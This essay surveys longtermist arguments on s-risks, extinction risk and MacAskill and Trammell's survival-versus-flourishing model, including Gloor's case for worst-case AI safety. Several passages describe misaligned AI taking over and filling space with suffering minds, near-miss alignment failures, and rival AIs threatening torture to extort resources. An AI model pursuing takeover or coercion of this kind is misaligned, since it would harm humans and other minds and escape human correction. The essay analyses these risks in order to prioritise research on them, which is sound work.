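Anthis fears that future people will ignore the suffering of minds they find useful. Someone who also thinks that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness will rank the four aims differently. Lukas Gloor ranks them for such people in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). He puts reducing s-risks first, supports AI alignment if researchers guard against its worst failures, and sees little promise in reducing other extinction risks.

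### What makes a view downside-focused

Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. An upside-focused system mainly recommends bringing about good things, such as a vast population that flourishes for a very long time. The classification depends on facts as well as values. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, is upside-focused if there is more future happiness to create than suffering to prevent, but would become downside-focused on learning that nearly every possible future is dreadful.

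Other views are downside-focused on almost any forecast. Antifrustrationists think that a frustrated desire is bad, but that creating a desire and then satisfying it is no better than never creating it. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, are usually downside-focused too, even if they agree that adding happy people improves the world. People who care only about those already alive could be downside-focused or not, because today's people might gain extremely long and happy lives.

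For views that trade happiness against suffering, Gloor puts the dividing line very roughly at the point where extreme suffering matters 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as much as the best happiness. He warns that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so a ratio means little unless one says which experiences it compares. Most people find agony stronger than joy, but this may only reflect how we evolved. An animal that could make itself blissful at will would stop looking for food, so natural selection would have favored limits on pleasure that engineered minds might not have.

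Some readers object that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything. Someone who cares only about suffering would see no value in a utopia, while someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness would agree with a classical utilitarian about most futures. The label is more useful for predicting which projects people will support than for describing their moral theories.

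### Why s-risks come first

Gloor compares two imaginary futures. In "business as usual", Earth goes on indefinitely as it is now, with its poverty, disease and factory farms, and no suffering exists anywhere else. In "astronomical suffering", civilisation spreads through space and fills it with miserable beings. He gives each a probability of 10%. If the first contains one unit of suffering and the second a billion, turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected suffering. Cutting the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would prevent 0.01 × 10<sup>9</sup>, or ten million units.

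An s-risk can also occur in a future that most people would call wonderful. If 99% of an enormous population live very well and 1% suffer terribly, that 1% may far outnumber everyone who has ever lived. Nearly everybody would want to rescue them without changing the rest of that future. Preventing the happy lives as well would be an acceptable solution under only a few value systems.

Large-scale suffering has had many causes, including natural selection, economic competition, hatred, indifference, war and sadism. Each may be unlikely to produce suffering on a cosmic scale, but one is enough. If six independent causes each had a hypothetical 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%. Gloor finds the long decline in violence only mildly reassuring. The worst wars and famines may cause most of the harm, in which case we can learn little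 about them from a few quiet decades.

Gloor thinks futures as bad as his second scenario are very rare, and that most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain happiness. But he guesses that a nearly ideal future is about 40 times less likely than all the space-settling futures with much less happiness combined.

### Why extinction risk ranks low

If humanity died out and nothing took its place, nobody could settle space and fill it with suffering. Extinction would also end humanity's chance to relieve suffering elsewhere, but the universe looks empty, so Gloor thinks downside-focused people have more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

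Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars doesn't necessarily increase suffering, because these disasters are much more likely to wreck civilisation than to end it. Gloor estimates that 80–93% of them would only delay the settlement of space. The survivors would eventually rebuild, perhaps with crueller values or more hostile governments.

A short calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *q* be the chance that civilisation recovers, and suppose that the rebuilt civilisation would cause *k* times as much suffering as ours. With the catastrophe, expected suffering is *qk*. Without it, expected suffering is 1. Preventing the catastrophe therefore reduces suffering only if

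$$k>\frac{1}{q}$$

The rebuilt civilisation has to be about 8% worse than ours if *q* is 93%, and 25% worse if *q* is 80%. Gloor thinks it would probably be worse, but tentatively doubts that the difference is large enough. Nobody can forecast to within a few per cent how much worse a civilisation rebuilt after a nuclear war would be, so his claim that this work is unpromising for downside-focused people is much easier to defend than the claim that it harms their aims.

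He is slightly more confident about projects that only make recovery more likely, and so only raise *q*, but real projects rarely do only that. For example, new foods that people could produce after a disaster might merely help survivors rebuild sooner and from a less damaged society, which could be safer.

### Alignment and near misses

AI is different because a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would probably go on to settle space. If it didn't care about suffering, it would create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful, for instance by simulating the history of evolution. It might also fight or threaten other AI systems. An AI that did care would accept slower research or less efficient machines to avoid such suffering. Gloor therefore thinks alignment can serve downside-focused people as well as those who hope for utopia.

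Gloor's main worry is that alignment work also makes near misses more likely, and the worst near misses may contain more suffering than an ordinary failure. An AI that only maximizes paperclips has no reason to create minds except as tools. An AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible will fill space with minds, and if its designers have misunderstood happiness, many of those minds could be miserable. Designers might also adopt a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, and their AI might run beautiful simulations of nature containing countless such minds.

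Even completely successful alignment carries a danger if other AI systems exist. A rival AI could threaten to torture the beings that an aligned AI wants to protect unless the aligned AI hands over its resources. This threat would not work against an AI that cared only about paperclips.

Suppose that an ordinary misaligned AI would cause 10 units of suffering. An alignment programme has a 60% chance of full success with no suffering, a 39% chance of ordinary failure, and a 1% chance of a near miss that causes 1,000 units. Expected suffering is then

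$$0.39\times10+0.01\times1{,}000=13.9$$

which is worse than having no programme at all. If more careful design cuts the chance of the terrible near miss to 0.1%, and ordinary failures make up the difference, expected suffering falls to about 5. For someone who also values full success at +1,000, the two programmes are worth about 586 and 595, so both look excellent. All these figures are invented, but they show why one group may hardly notice a precaution that decides the matter for the other.

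Gloor recommends "worst-case AI safety", which prioritizes avoiding especially bad failures. One approach is to make systems corrigible, meaning that people can still correct them after finding a flaw. Another is to begin with a limited system that prevents arms races and doesn't try to embody human values in full. He considers alignment work strongly positive with such precautions and neutral or slightly positive without them. He also ranks AI policy very high because racing leads developers to rush.

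He last revised the essay in 2021, and his baseline was an AI with more or less random goals. Language models' knowledge of human values, which Ord welcomed, probably makes success more likely, but it may also make near misses more likely.

### How a wider moral circle could backfire

Gloor includes concern for non-human minds among the things that both upside-focused and downside-focused people should want. But people can care about a group of beings without wanting to reduce their suffering. Conservationists care about wild animals and want more wilderness, while people who worry about wild animals' suffering may want less. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, use this conflict as an example of unrelated values that recommend opposite actions. They also mention a worry of Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. Tomasik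 expects that if later generations decided physical processes were sentient, they would try to make those processes livelier, which he would oppose.

Extortion adds another problem, since others could threaten to harm any being that a powerful AI cares about. A campaign that stresses suffering, and not merely the value of other minds, would avoid the conservationist's mistake, but it would not protect beings from these threats. Their protection depends on AI systems learning to bargain peacefully.

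### How the sign of the future depends on two numbers

People who aren't sure how much weight suffering deserves need to know whether the expected value of the future is positive. If it is negative and extinction has a value of zero, work that only raises the chance of survival does harm.

Suppose survival leads either to a very good future with 100 units of happiness or, with probability *p*, to a very bad one with 100 units of suffering. Let each unit of suffering count *w* times as much as a unit of happiness. The expected value is

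$$100(1-p)-100wp$$

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *w*).

| Weight on suffering | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 90 | 60 | *p* = 50% |
| 10 | 89 | 45 | −120 | *p* ≈ 9% |
| 100 | −1 | −405 | −1,920 | *p* ≈ 1% |

Two people can therefore disagree about whether survival is good even if they both put the chance of a very bad future at 5%, because one uses a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 100. They can also disagree if they both use a weight of 10 but one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 20%.

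At a weight of 100, the future needn't go badly wrong to count as bad. If 99% of people are certain to be happy and 1% are certain to be as miserable as the rest are happy, the future's value is 99 − 100, or −1.

### The case for a positive answer

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spreading through space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and insects, which may suffer too, outnumber humans by at least a hundred million to one. Whether this future has positive value depends on how much a small animal's welfare counts. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much if welfare is weighted by the number of neurons, but a thousandth as much if it is weighted by the square root of that number. Their model gives a positive value with the first weighting and a negative one with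 the second, and they place little confidence in either.

Their main argument is about what powerful people will want in the future, which may match what we would want after ideal reflection, be unrelated to it, or be exactly opposed to it. Exact opposition seems unlikely, since even a paperclip-making AI would not aim to prevent happiness. Unrelated preferences can still do great harm as a side effect, as factory farming does. But for the same resources, minds designed to be happy should contain far more happiness than minds used for work contain suffering, and far more people want to create happiness than misery.

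Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect good futures to contain much more value than bad futures contain disvalue. If the bad future contained 1 unit of suffering instead of 100, the table's bottom right entry would change from −1,920 to +60. Their argument is strong if most suffering would be accidental, but weaker against Gloor's near misses, where an AI deliberately creates enormous numbers of minds and gets their happiness wrong.

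They also question whether extinction should be given a value of zero. If humans disappear, another species on Earth might evolve intelligence and settle space, or aliens might settle our part of it. People who expect human descendants to cause terrible suffering should usually expect these other species to cause even more, so they have more reason than optimists to view human survival more favourably.

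Our descendants might find suffering elsewhere that they could relieve. Using what they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, and assume that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to relieving what is bad. They also assume that altruists control 40 times as many resources as people who want to do harm. On these guesses, about 5% of resources would relieve existing harm and 2.5% would create new harm. They regard this two-to-one ratio as an upper bound. It leaves out suffering that people would cause by accident, the kind Gloor fears most.

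Finally, work against extinction often also prevents lesser catastrophes and encourages countries to cooperate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing lesser catastrophes is worth about half as much in the long run as preventing extinction itself. They conclude that reducing extinction risk from causes other than AI is good on most consequentialist views and roughly neutral on the most sceptical view they consider.

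### What critics dispute

Some critics accept that few people will want misery but deny that happiness can always make up for it. Ordinary total utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a world of blissful people with no suffering is worse than a world where even more people live in constant agony, if the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

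Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't avoid the result, since ten times as many barely good lives would restore it. One can avoid it by holding that no amount of happiness compensates for sufficiently extreme suffering. This makes *w* infinite in the two-outcome model, so any chance of a very bad future makes survival bad.

Many people will find that harder to accept than the conclusion it avoids. The discussion of *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* considers a personal version of the choice, in which someone endures the worst possible torture in exchange for as much happiness as they like, for as long as they like. Some people would refuse but think a perfectly rational and selfish pleasure-seeker would accept. They have reason to suspect that their refusal reflects the limits of human imagination.

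The critics also have empirical doubts about how well the future will go. A good future may require many things to go right together, while one serious mistake could be enough to cause vast suffering. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been proved wrong by factory farming. Groups that ignore suffering may also expand faster than groups that use resources to prevent it, and so end up controlling more of space.

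In reply to a similar worry, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that competition may favour patience more than selfishness, because patient altruists also have reasons to survive and gather resources. This explains how altruism could last, but avoiding suffering would still put altruists at a competitive disadvantage. However, Brauner and Grosse-Holz report Carl Shulman's view that people who want to create value would be only slightly slower to expand.

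### Survive now and decide later

Some argue that uncertainty about whether the future would be good or bad is a reason to prevent extinction. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can work out whether settling space is good and stay at home if it isn't, whereas extinction can't be reversed. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Anthis's objection was that an open choice is worth little unless the people who inherit it choose well. An example from Brauner and Grosse-Holz shows how much this matters. They imagine an even chance that ideal reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view, and an even chance that good people will control the future. The values in their example are:

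| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can stay at home |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

If each of the four cases has a probability of 25%, the expected value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, so the option is worth 2.5. It removes the loss of 10 but leaves the loss of 100, because indifferent people wouldn't use it.

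Gloor likewise says that the plan gets people to follow suffering-focused ethics only in the future where it is least needed, because careful, compassionate people would avoid most terrible outcomes anyway. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* also warns against relying on future people to avoid s-risks by default, and *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy master's thesis, argues for the claim in its title.

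Even well-meaning descendants could avoid settlement only if they understood its consequences, resisted the profits from it, and stopped every group from leaving. In one of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's models, where the future's value has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, this option is worth only 0.07.

Gloor still gives some weight to preventing extinction, because later generations may learn facts that change the assessment, such as that the universe contains a great deal of suffering they could relieve. But he rejects the stronger claim that even a 1–20% credence in upside-focused views makes preventing extinction a top priority.

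### Whether anyone can judge the sign

All these estimates assume that people can judge the far future at least slightly better than chance. Jim Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, questions whether they can. Deciding whether human survival is good in the long run requires weighing the behaviour of aliens, the values of our successors, and considerations nobody has thought of yet. Two experts who know the same arguments may still disagree, because each must eventually rely on intuitions they can't support with further argument.

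Buhler suggests that evolution may explain the hopeful intuitions. People who wanted humanity to continue and grow may have had more children, whether or not they were right about the far future. His earlier post, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, argues more broadly that beliefs about what helps the far future depend on judgement calls that evolution never penalised anyone for getting wrong, so nobody is entitled to hold such beliefs firmly.

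One reader objected in the comments on Buhler's essay that people can invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief. Nobody has shown that optimism about the distant future is heritable. Many people also feel that creating happy people is neither good nor bad, which would be surprising if evolution had given us strong intuitions in favour of more births. Buhler answered that he needs only the comparative claim that believing humanity should survive and multiply seems more helpful to reproduction than believing the opposite.

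The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects on different grounds. He argues that every belief, including the belief that an external world exists, rests on starting points nobody can prove. He also points out that evolution disposes us to think pain is bad, which gives us no reason to doubt that it is. He thinks the judgement that everyone's death would be bad is sound, and that a speculative story about evolution is far too weak to overturn it. He adds that someone can be very uncertain how the future will go and still be confident that it is good on average.

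Chappell's reply works well against the idea that any reliance on intuition is a mistake, but it is less persuasive about the far future. As another reader pointed out, "everyone's death would be bad" is persuasive largely because of the people who would die, and the dispute is about those who would never be born. Chappell answered that he meant to include the loss of future people, but everyday experience gives us little help in judging whether their happiness would outweigh their suffering over billions of years.

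Others in the exchange prefer to give a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single figure. If *p* could be anything from 1% to 30% and suffering has a weight of 10, the expected value in the two-outcome model could be anything from 89 to −230, so the calculation doesn't settle whether it is positive or negative. Chappell replies that suspending judgement isn't automatically more responsible than using one's best judgement, and can be worse.

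Buhler doesn't claim that his argument makes pessimism more reasonable, and the broader version also casts doubt on Gloor's ranking. In the alignment example, whether the programme increased suffering depended on a difference of less than one percentage point in the chance of a near miss, and nobody can measure such a chance. Someone who gives up on judging the far future can still work to prevent extinction for the sake of the eight billion people alive today.

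### Why a negative answer doesn't justify harm

Suffering-focused writers don't conclude that anyone should hurt people or make extinction more likely. Gloor says that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risk. He thinks morality includes duties to respect and cooperate with other people as well as concern for suffering. Most people want to live and want humanity to continue, and someone who takes those goals seriously can't treat their lives as an obstacle to reducing suffering.

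Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Population ethics is so difficult that anyone who now gives suffering overwhelming weight might change their mind after more thought, and nobody could undo an extinction. Ordinary prohibitions on violence exist partly because people who feel certain that some great good justifies killing are so often wrong.

Violence would also probably defeat its own purpose. Most catastrophes would leave survivors, who might rebuild a crueller civilisation, and an attack would discredit everyone else who works to reduce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, who says it isn't "ethically fruitful to contemplate destroying human civilisation". Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty of nature. Tomasik doesn't support work to reduce extinction risks other than AI, but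 he recommends that people with his values focus on projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

Gloor proposes cooperation between the two camps. Both can support careful AI development, better international relations and concern for non-human minds. Each can also avoid projects that would greatly set back the other's goals for only a small benefit. People who fund protection against pandemics, for example, could also fund AI safety work that targets the worst failures, which would offset some of the added risk that downside-focused people see in human survival.

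## Making the future better or making it secure: MacAskill and Trammell's model

Someone who expects the future to be good on balance still has to choose between making survival more likely and making the future better if we survive. William MacAskill and the economist Phil Trammell compare these options using a model with only two factors in *Supplement* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*. They conclude that improving the future is at least comparable in priority to securing it.

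### From expected value to two factors

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They set aside everything before 2100, since longtermists think nearly all the value comes later. The rest depends on whether we survive this century:

$$E[V]=P(\text{survive})\,E[V\mid\text{survive}]+P(\text{fail})\,E[V\mid\text{fail}]$$

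They define survival so that the value after failure is approximately zero, and the second term disappears. They then divide the first term according to whether civilisation also survives later centuries, for instance the next billion years. If it survives this century but not the later ones, it misses almost all the value, so they count that case as zero too. This leaves

$$E[V]\approx P(\text{survive now})\times P(\text{survive later}\mid\text{survive now})\times E[V\mid\text{survive both}]$$

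They assume that nothing we do now changes the middle factor. It therefore multiplies the value of every option by the same number and can't affect their order, so they drop it:

$$E[V]\propto S\times F$$

*S*, for Surviving, is the chance of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe. *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we get through it and civilisation then lasts. MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive, because if it were negative, raising *S* would do harm.

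MacAskill and Trammell's model relies heavily on two definitions. A "best feasible future" is one at the 99.99th centile of your probability distribution over value, so you think there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one. It has a value of 100%, and extinction has a value of 0. An existential catastrophe is anything that practically guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They need this margin because an AI takeover is unlikely to leave a future worth exactly nothing. If only an exact zero counted as failure, nearly all current longtermist work would count as work on *F*.

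In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader objects that getting through this century isn't enough without Ord's existential security. MacAskill replies that later risk reduces the value of raising *S* and raising *F* by the same proportion. He adds that ways to reduce later risk, such as making human decisions wiser, look more like work on *F*. Another reader suggests as a counterexample that settling other planets might make civilisation safer without making it better.

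### Where the four aims belong

Preventing extinction raises *S*. Aligning AI mostly raises *S* too, because the classic takeover scenario loses essentially all value. But if misaligned AI systems took over and built a civilisation worth 5% of the best feasible future, this would count as surviving in the model, and work to prevent or improve that outcome would affect *F*. MacAskill and Trammell admit this can be unintuitive. They considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but found the boundary too blurry. They also think some people should try to improve futures in which humans lose control.

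Moral circle expansion and work to avoid lock-in mostly affect *F*. A permanent constitution that ignored digital minds and halved the future's value would lower *F*. If the constitution took effect this century and left the future worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible future, it would lower *S* instead.

S-risks affect *F* as well, because a future of vast suffering has a value far below zero. A galaxy full of miserable beings therefore counts as "surviving", although Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe. Someone with Gloor's priorities would find their main concern under Flourishing.

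### How much there is to gain

With the earlier figures of 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, the expected value is 8%. Raising *S* by one percentage point increases it to 8.1%, while raising *F* by one point increases it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. *S* is 20 points short of its maximum, so a 1% cut in the shortfall adds 0.2 points to *S* and 0.02 points to the expected value. *F* is 90 points short, so a 1% cut adds 0.9 points to *F* and 0.72 points to the expected value. The gain from improving *F* is 36 times as large. In general, the ratio is *S*/*F* for equal changes in percentage points, and for equal proportional cuts it is

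$$\frac{S/(1-S)}{F/(1-F)}$$

They consider a range of estimates reasonable:

| *S* | *F* | Gain from one point of *F*, relative to one point of *S* | Gain from a 1% cut in *F*'s shortfall, relative to *S*'s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

They lean towards the higher ratios and settle on roughly 100. (The final row of their own table for proportional cuts misprints the two gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801, where the correct figures are 0.000001 and 0.009801. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a repost of the text, repeats the misprint. The ratio of 9,801 is right.)

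MacAskill (2025) makes the same point in *Introducing Better Futures*. If *S* is 80%, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as eliminating this century's existential risk.

Both ratios are above 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* warns that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. With *F* at 10%, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 90% for the argument to fail. For someone who puts it at 50%, improving the future still has nine times the scale of preventing catastrophe. Readers who objected that alignment is harder than most forecasters realise may well be right, but that alone doesn't reverse the comparison.

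The estimate of *S* has a more serious problem. To show that most people expect us to survive, Forethought cites forecasts of extinction this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, along with Ord's figure for existential risk. But in the model, failure also includes getting stuck with any future worth less than 0.1% of the best, and on some moral views even very pleasant futures fall below that threshold. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

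Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 40% chance that civilisation soon locks itself into a small, happy future of this kind, and a 40% chance of a future worth 20%. If only extinction counts as failure, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. Under the model's definitions, *S* is 40% and *F* is 20%. The product is 8% either way, but the ratio for proportional cuts falls from 36 to 2.7. These figures are invented, but they show that much of the difference in scale can depend on which futures count as failures. Under the model's definitions, a campaign to persuade a contented civilisation to settle more galaxies would also count as work on survival, which hardly anyone would expect.

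### Why great futures may be a narrow target

The case for a low *F* begins with the claim that few of the futures we might reach come close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one. They define amounts of value through gambles. If a happy, free and peaceful world of a hundred billion people is worth less than half as much as the best future, then a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than getting that world for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

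Their main worry is moral error. People might be satisfied with their civilisation and still lose most of the value they could have had, because they want the wrong things. Many moral views imply that the world has already gone badly wrong. A religious person may think that most people follow the wrong faith, an opponent of abortion may think that more than 70 million killings take place every year, and a socialist may think that most workers live under an unjust system. If any of these views is right, most people have failed to notice a catastrophe.

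Digital minds create new opportunities for error. If people own them as they own software, the minds might live much worse lives than they could. If digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter most. Developers might also create vast numbers of happy minds for single tasks and then switch them off. The total view could favour this, but on a critical-level view, where a life improves the world only if its lifetime wellbeing exceeds some positive level, the same population could be worse than no population at all.

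Similar disagreements would affect every other part of the future. If only pleasant experience matters, lives full of friendship, art and discovery may waste resources that could have produced far more bliss, whereas if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines has almost none of the value it could have had. Letting whoever reaches the stars first claim them could put nearly all resources in a few hands, but dividing them equally could give most of them to people who would waste them.

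Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one serious failure spoils the result. If four factors score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is only 0.03. In a simple version of the model, there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected product is

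$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5\approx 0.03$$

A future at the 99.9th centile is worth about 0.48, and the average future is about 6.5% as good as that.

The model's result depends almost entirely on multiplying its five factors. If value were their average instead, the expected future would be worth 0.5, making it at least half as good as any other. Multiplication suits cases where one failure ruins everything, such as a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing. It is less clearly right for diversity, since many people would think a universe of happy but fairly similar people was still very good.

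### Views that are easier to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether a limit on how good the future can be makes the target wider depends on how one combines good and bad things. Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which can never exceed 1, and that *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(1 + *x*). One future contains ten units of good and one of bad, and another contains five units of good and none of bad.

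| How one combines good and bad | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the bad, then apply the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Apply the limit to each, then subtract | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Applying the limit to good and bad separately makes small amounts of suffering extremely important. If one happy star system gets a civilisation more than halfway to the upper limit, one miserable star system gets it more than halfway to the lower limit. So a civilisation with 10<sup>22</sup> star systems would lose over half its possible value because of a single miserable one.

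Subtracting misery from happiness first makes great futures much easier to reach, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, the future is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that great futures are easy to reach only on a narrow range of moral views, none of them very plausible.

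People who aren't sure which view is right may disagree about how much risk to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of the happy world of a hundred billion people and 5% chances of a near-best future and extinction, with an ambitious option that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Their illustrative values for these outcomes imply the following totals:

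| View of value | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit in either direction | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits in both directions | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| A limit on good but not on bad | 0.77 | −999 |

Different ways of weighing the views against each other favour different options, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which way is correct.

### Whether people would aim for the best

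A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would similarly aim for the best outcome.

MacAskill and Trammell think today's moral agreement is little evidence that people will agree in the future. Nearly everyone values health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, people who want to maximise pleasure and people who want to satisfy preferences will start to want different things. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

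Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it seems. We judge history by modern values, so history unsurprisingly seems to have moved towards them. Many improvements happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do these things, and a company could design digital workers who never complain.

Advanced AI could greatly increase moral reflection, but people may not want to act on the results. Politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out plans rather than whether the plans are wrong. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

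Agreeing on a moral theory wouldn't be enough, because two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect two people to reach the same answer through reflection if there are no objective moral facts.

The prospect of trade between groups with different values makes them more hopeful. Considerations like these changed MacAskill's estimate of *F*. He put it below 1% in his book *What We Owe The Future*, later raised it to nearly 10%, and settled on 5–10% after more analysis.

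MacAskill's revision reduced the comparative scale of the problem at least fivefold, although nobody had learned anything new about the world. With *S* at 80%, the ratio for proportional cuts is 396 if *F* is 1%, 76 if it is 5% and 36 if it is 10%.

### Which worlds get saved

So far, the model treats a world saved from catastrophe as no worse than any other. MacAskill and Trammell think such worlds would usually be worse, because a civilisation that nearly destroyed itself is probably badly run in other ways.

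In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%. A badly run one has a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average *F* is 10%. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if somebody hadn't prevented it. The probability that the world is badly run rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.38}{0.5\times0.38+0.5\times0.02}=95\%$$

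The expected value of the saved future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe does only about a fifth as much good as we would estimate from the average. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to think that work on *F* mostly succeeds in worlds with an unusually low chance of survival.

The argument depends on why the risk is high. If it is high because governments are reckless, the saved world probably does have other problems. But if it is high because alignment is technically difficult, that tells us little about how good people's values are. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill replies that if your work made the difference, then the problem was solvable and nobody else had solved it, which suggests a badly run world. This is a fair point, but it supports a smaller discount than the fivefold one in the example,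 because a world can leave a hard technical problem to a few researchers without handling everything else badly.

Danger and value may have a common cause. MacAskill and Trammell note that far better algorithms may exist than anyone has found. These would make a sudden AI takeover more likely, but would also let a good civilisation produce more value with each computer. One commenter adds the example of competition between scientists, companies and countries, which has produced much human progress and also drives the race to build AI. MacAskill accepts most of this history, but doubts that competition would be as useful after AI had made the important discoveries. He calls his argument about saved worlds "a bit of a throwaway" and says he would like more discussion of it.

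### If another civilisation took our place

Human extinction is also less bad if somebody else would use the resources we left behind, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation. If no intelligent life from Earth settled our part of space, they think the chance that aliens would is perhaps about even. The possibility of another civilisation on Earth makes *S* higher than people usually assume, because a pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals might not end Earth's contribution to the universe.

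The possibility of aliens lowers *F*. Let *f* be the expected value of our future without aliens, *f*\* the value of the best feasible future, and *A* the fraction of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would divide the disputed resources equally and use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. Our presence then costs the aliens *fA*/2, so

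$$F=\frac{f-fA/2}{f^*-fA/2}$$

If *f* is 10, *f*\* is 100 and *A* is one half, *F* is 7.5/97.5, or 7.7% instead of 10%.

On the same figures, an AI takeover is worse than other threats to survival. Earth adds 7.5 to the value of the universe if humans survive, and 0 if a pandemic ends all intelligent life on Earth. If a worthless AI takes over and spreads, it also displaces aliens, so Earth's contribution is −2.5. Preventing the takeover is therefore worth 10, while preventing the extinction is worth 7.5. Anyone who takes alien civilisations seriously has a reason to rank alignment above protection against pandemics, even if the two threats are equally likely and equally hard to reduce.

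Strictly, a value of −2.5 is too far from zero to count as failing to survive, so under the definitions this kind of takeover would belong to *F* rather than *S*. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to win the argument by relabelling alignment research as work on Flourishing, so for this comparison they measure value from the level it would have after a worthless AI had taken over.

### Who will pay for each

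MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on *F* is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on *S*. Like Anthis, they expect self-interest to bring more money to work on survival. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 0.1% risk of death worth about $10,000 to each American and over $1 trillion to the country. Few people care nearly as much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use.

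One commenter doubts that the fear of death leads to much spending on prevention. Ageing kills most people, he points out, but they spend more on their local sports teams than on research to stop it. MacAskill answers that people feel very differently about dying in the next ten years. Another commenter observes that a race between developers can be dangerous even if they all want to live, because one who stops may let another go first. If the commenters are right, work on survival will stay more neglected than MacAskill expects, and the gap between it and work on making the future better will be smaller.

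### Whether the work can succeed

MacAskill thinks tractability is the strongest objection to putting better futures first. Low public interest makes a cause neglected, but it also makes progress harder. A campaign against pandemics can appeal to an existing fear, while a campaign for digital minds must first persuade people to care and may then face opposition from companies that profit from those minds.

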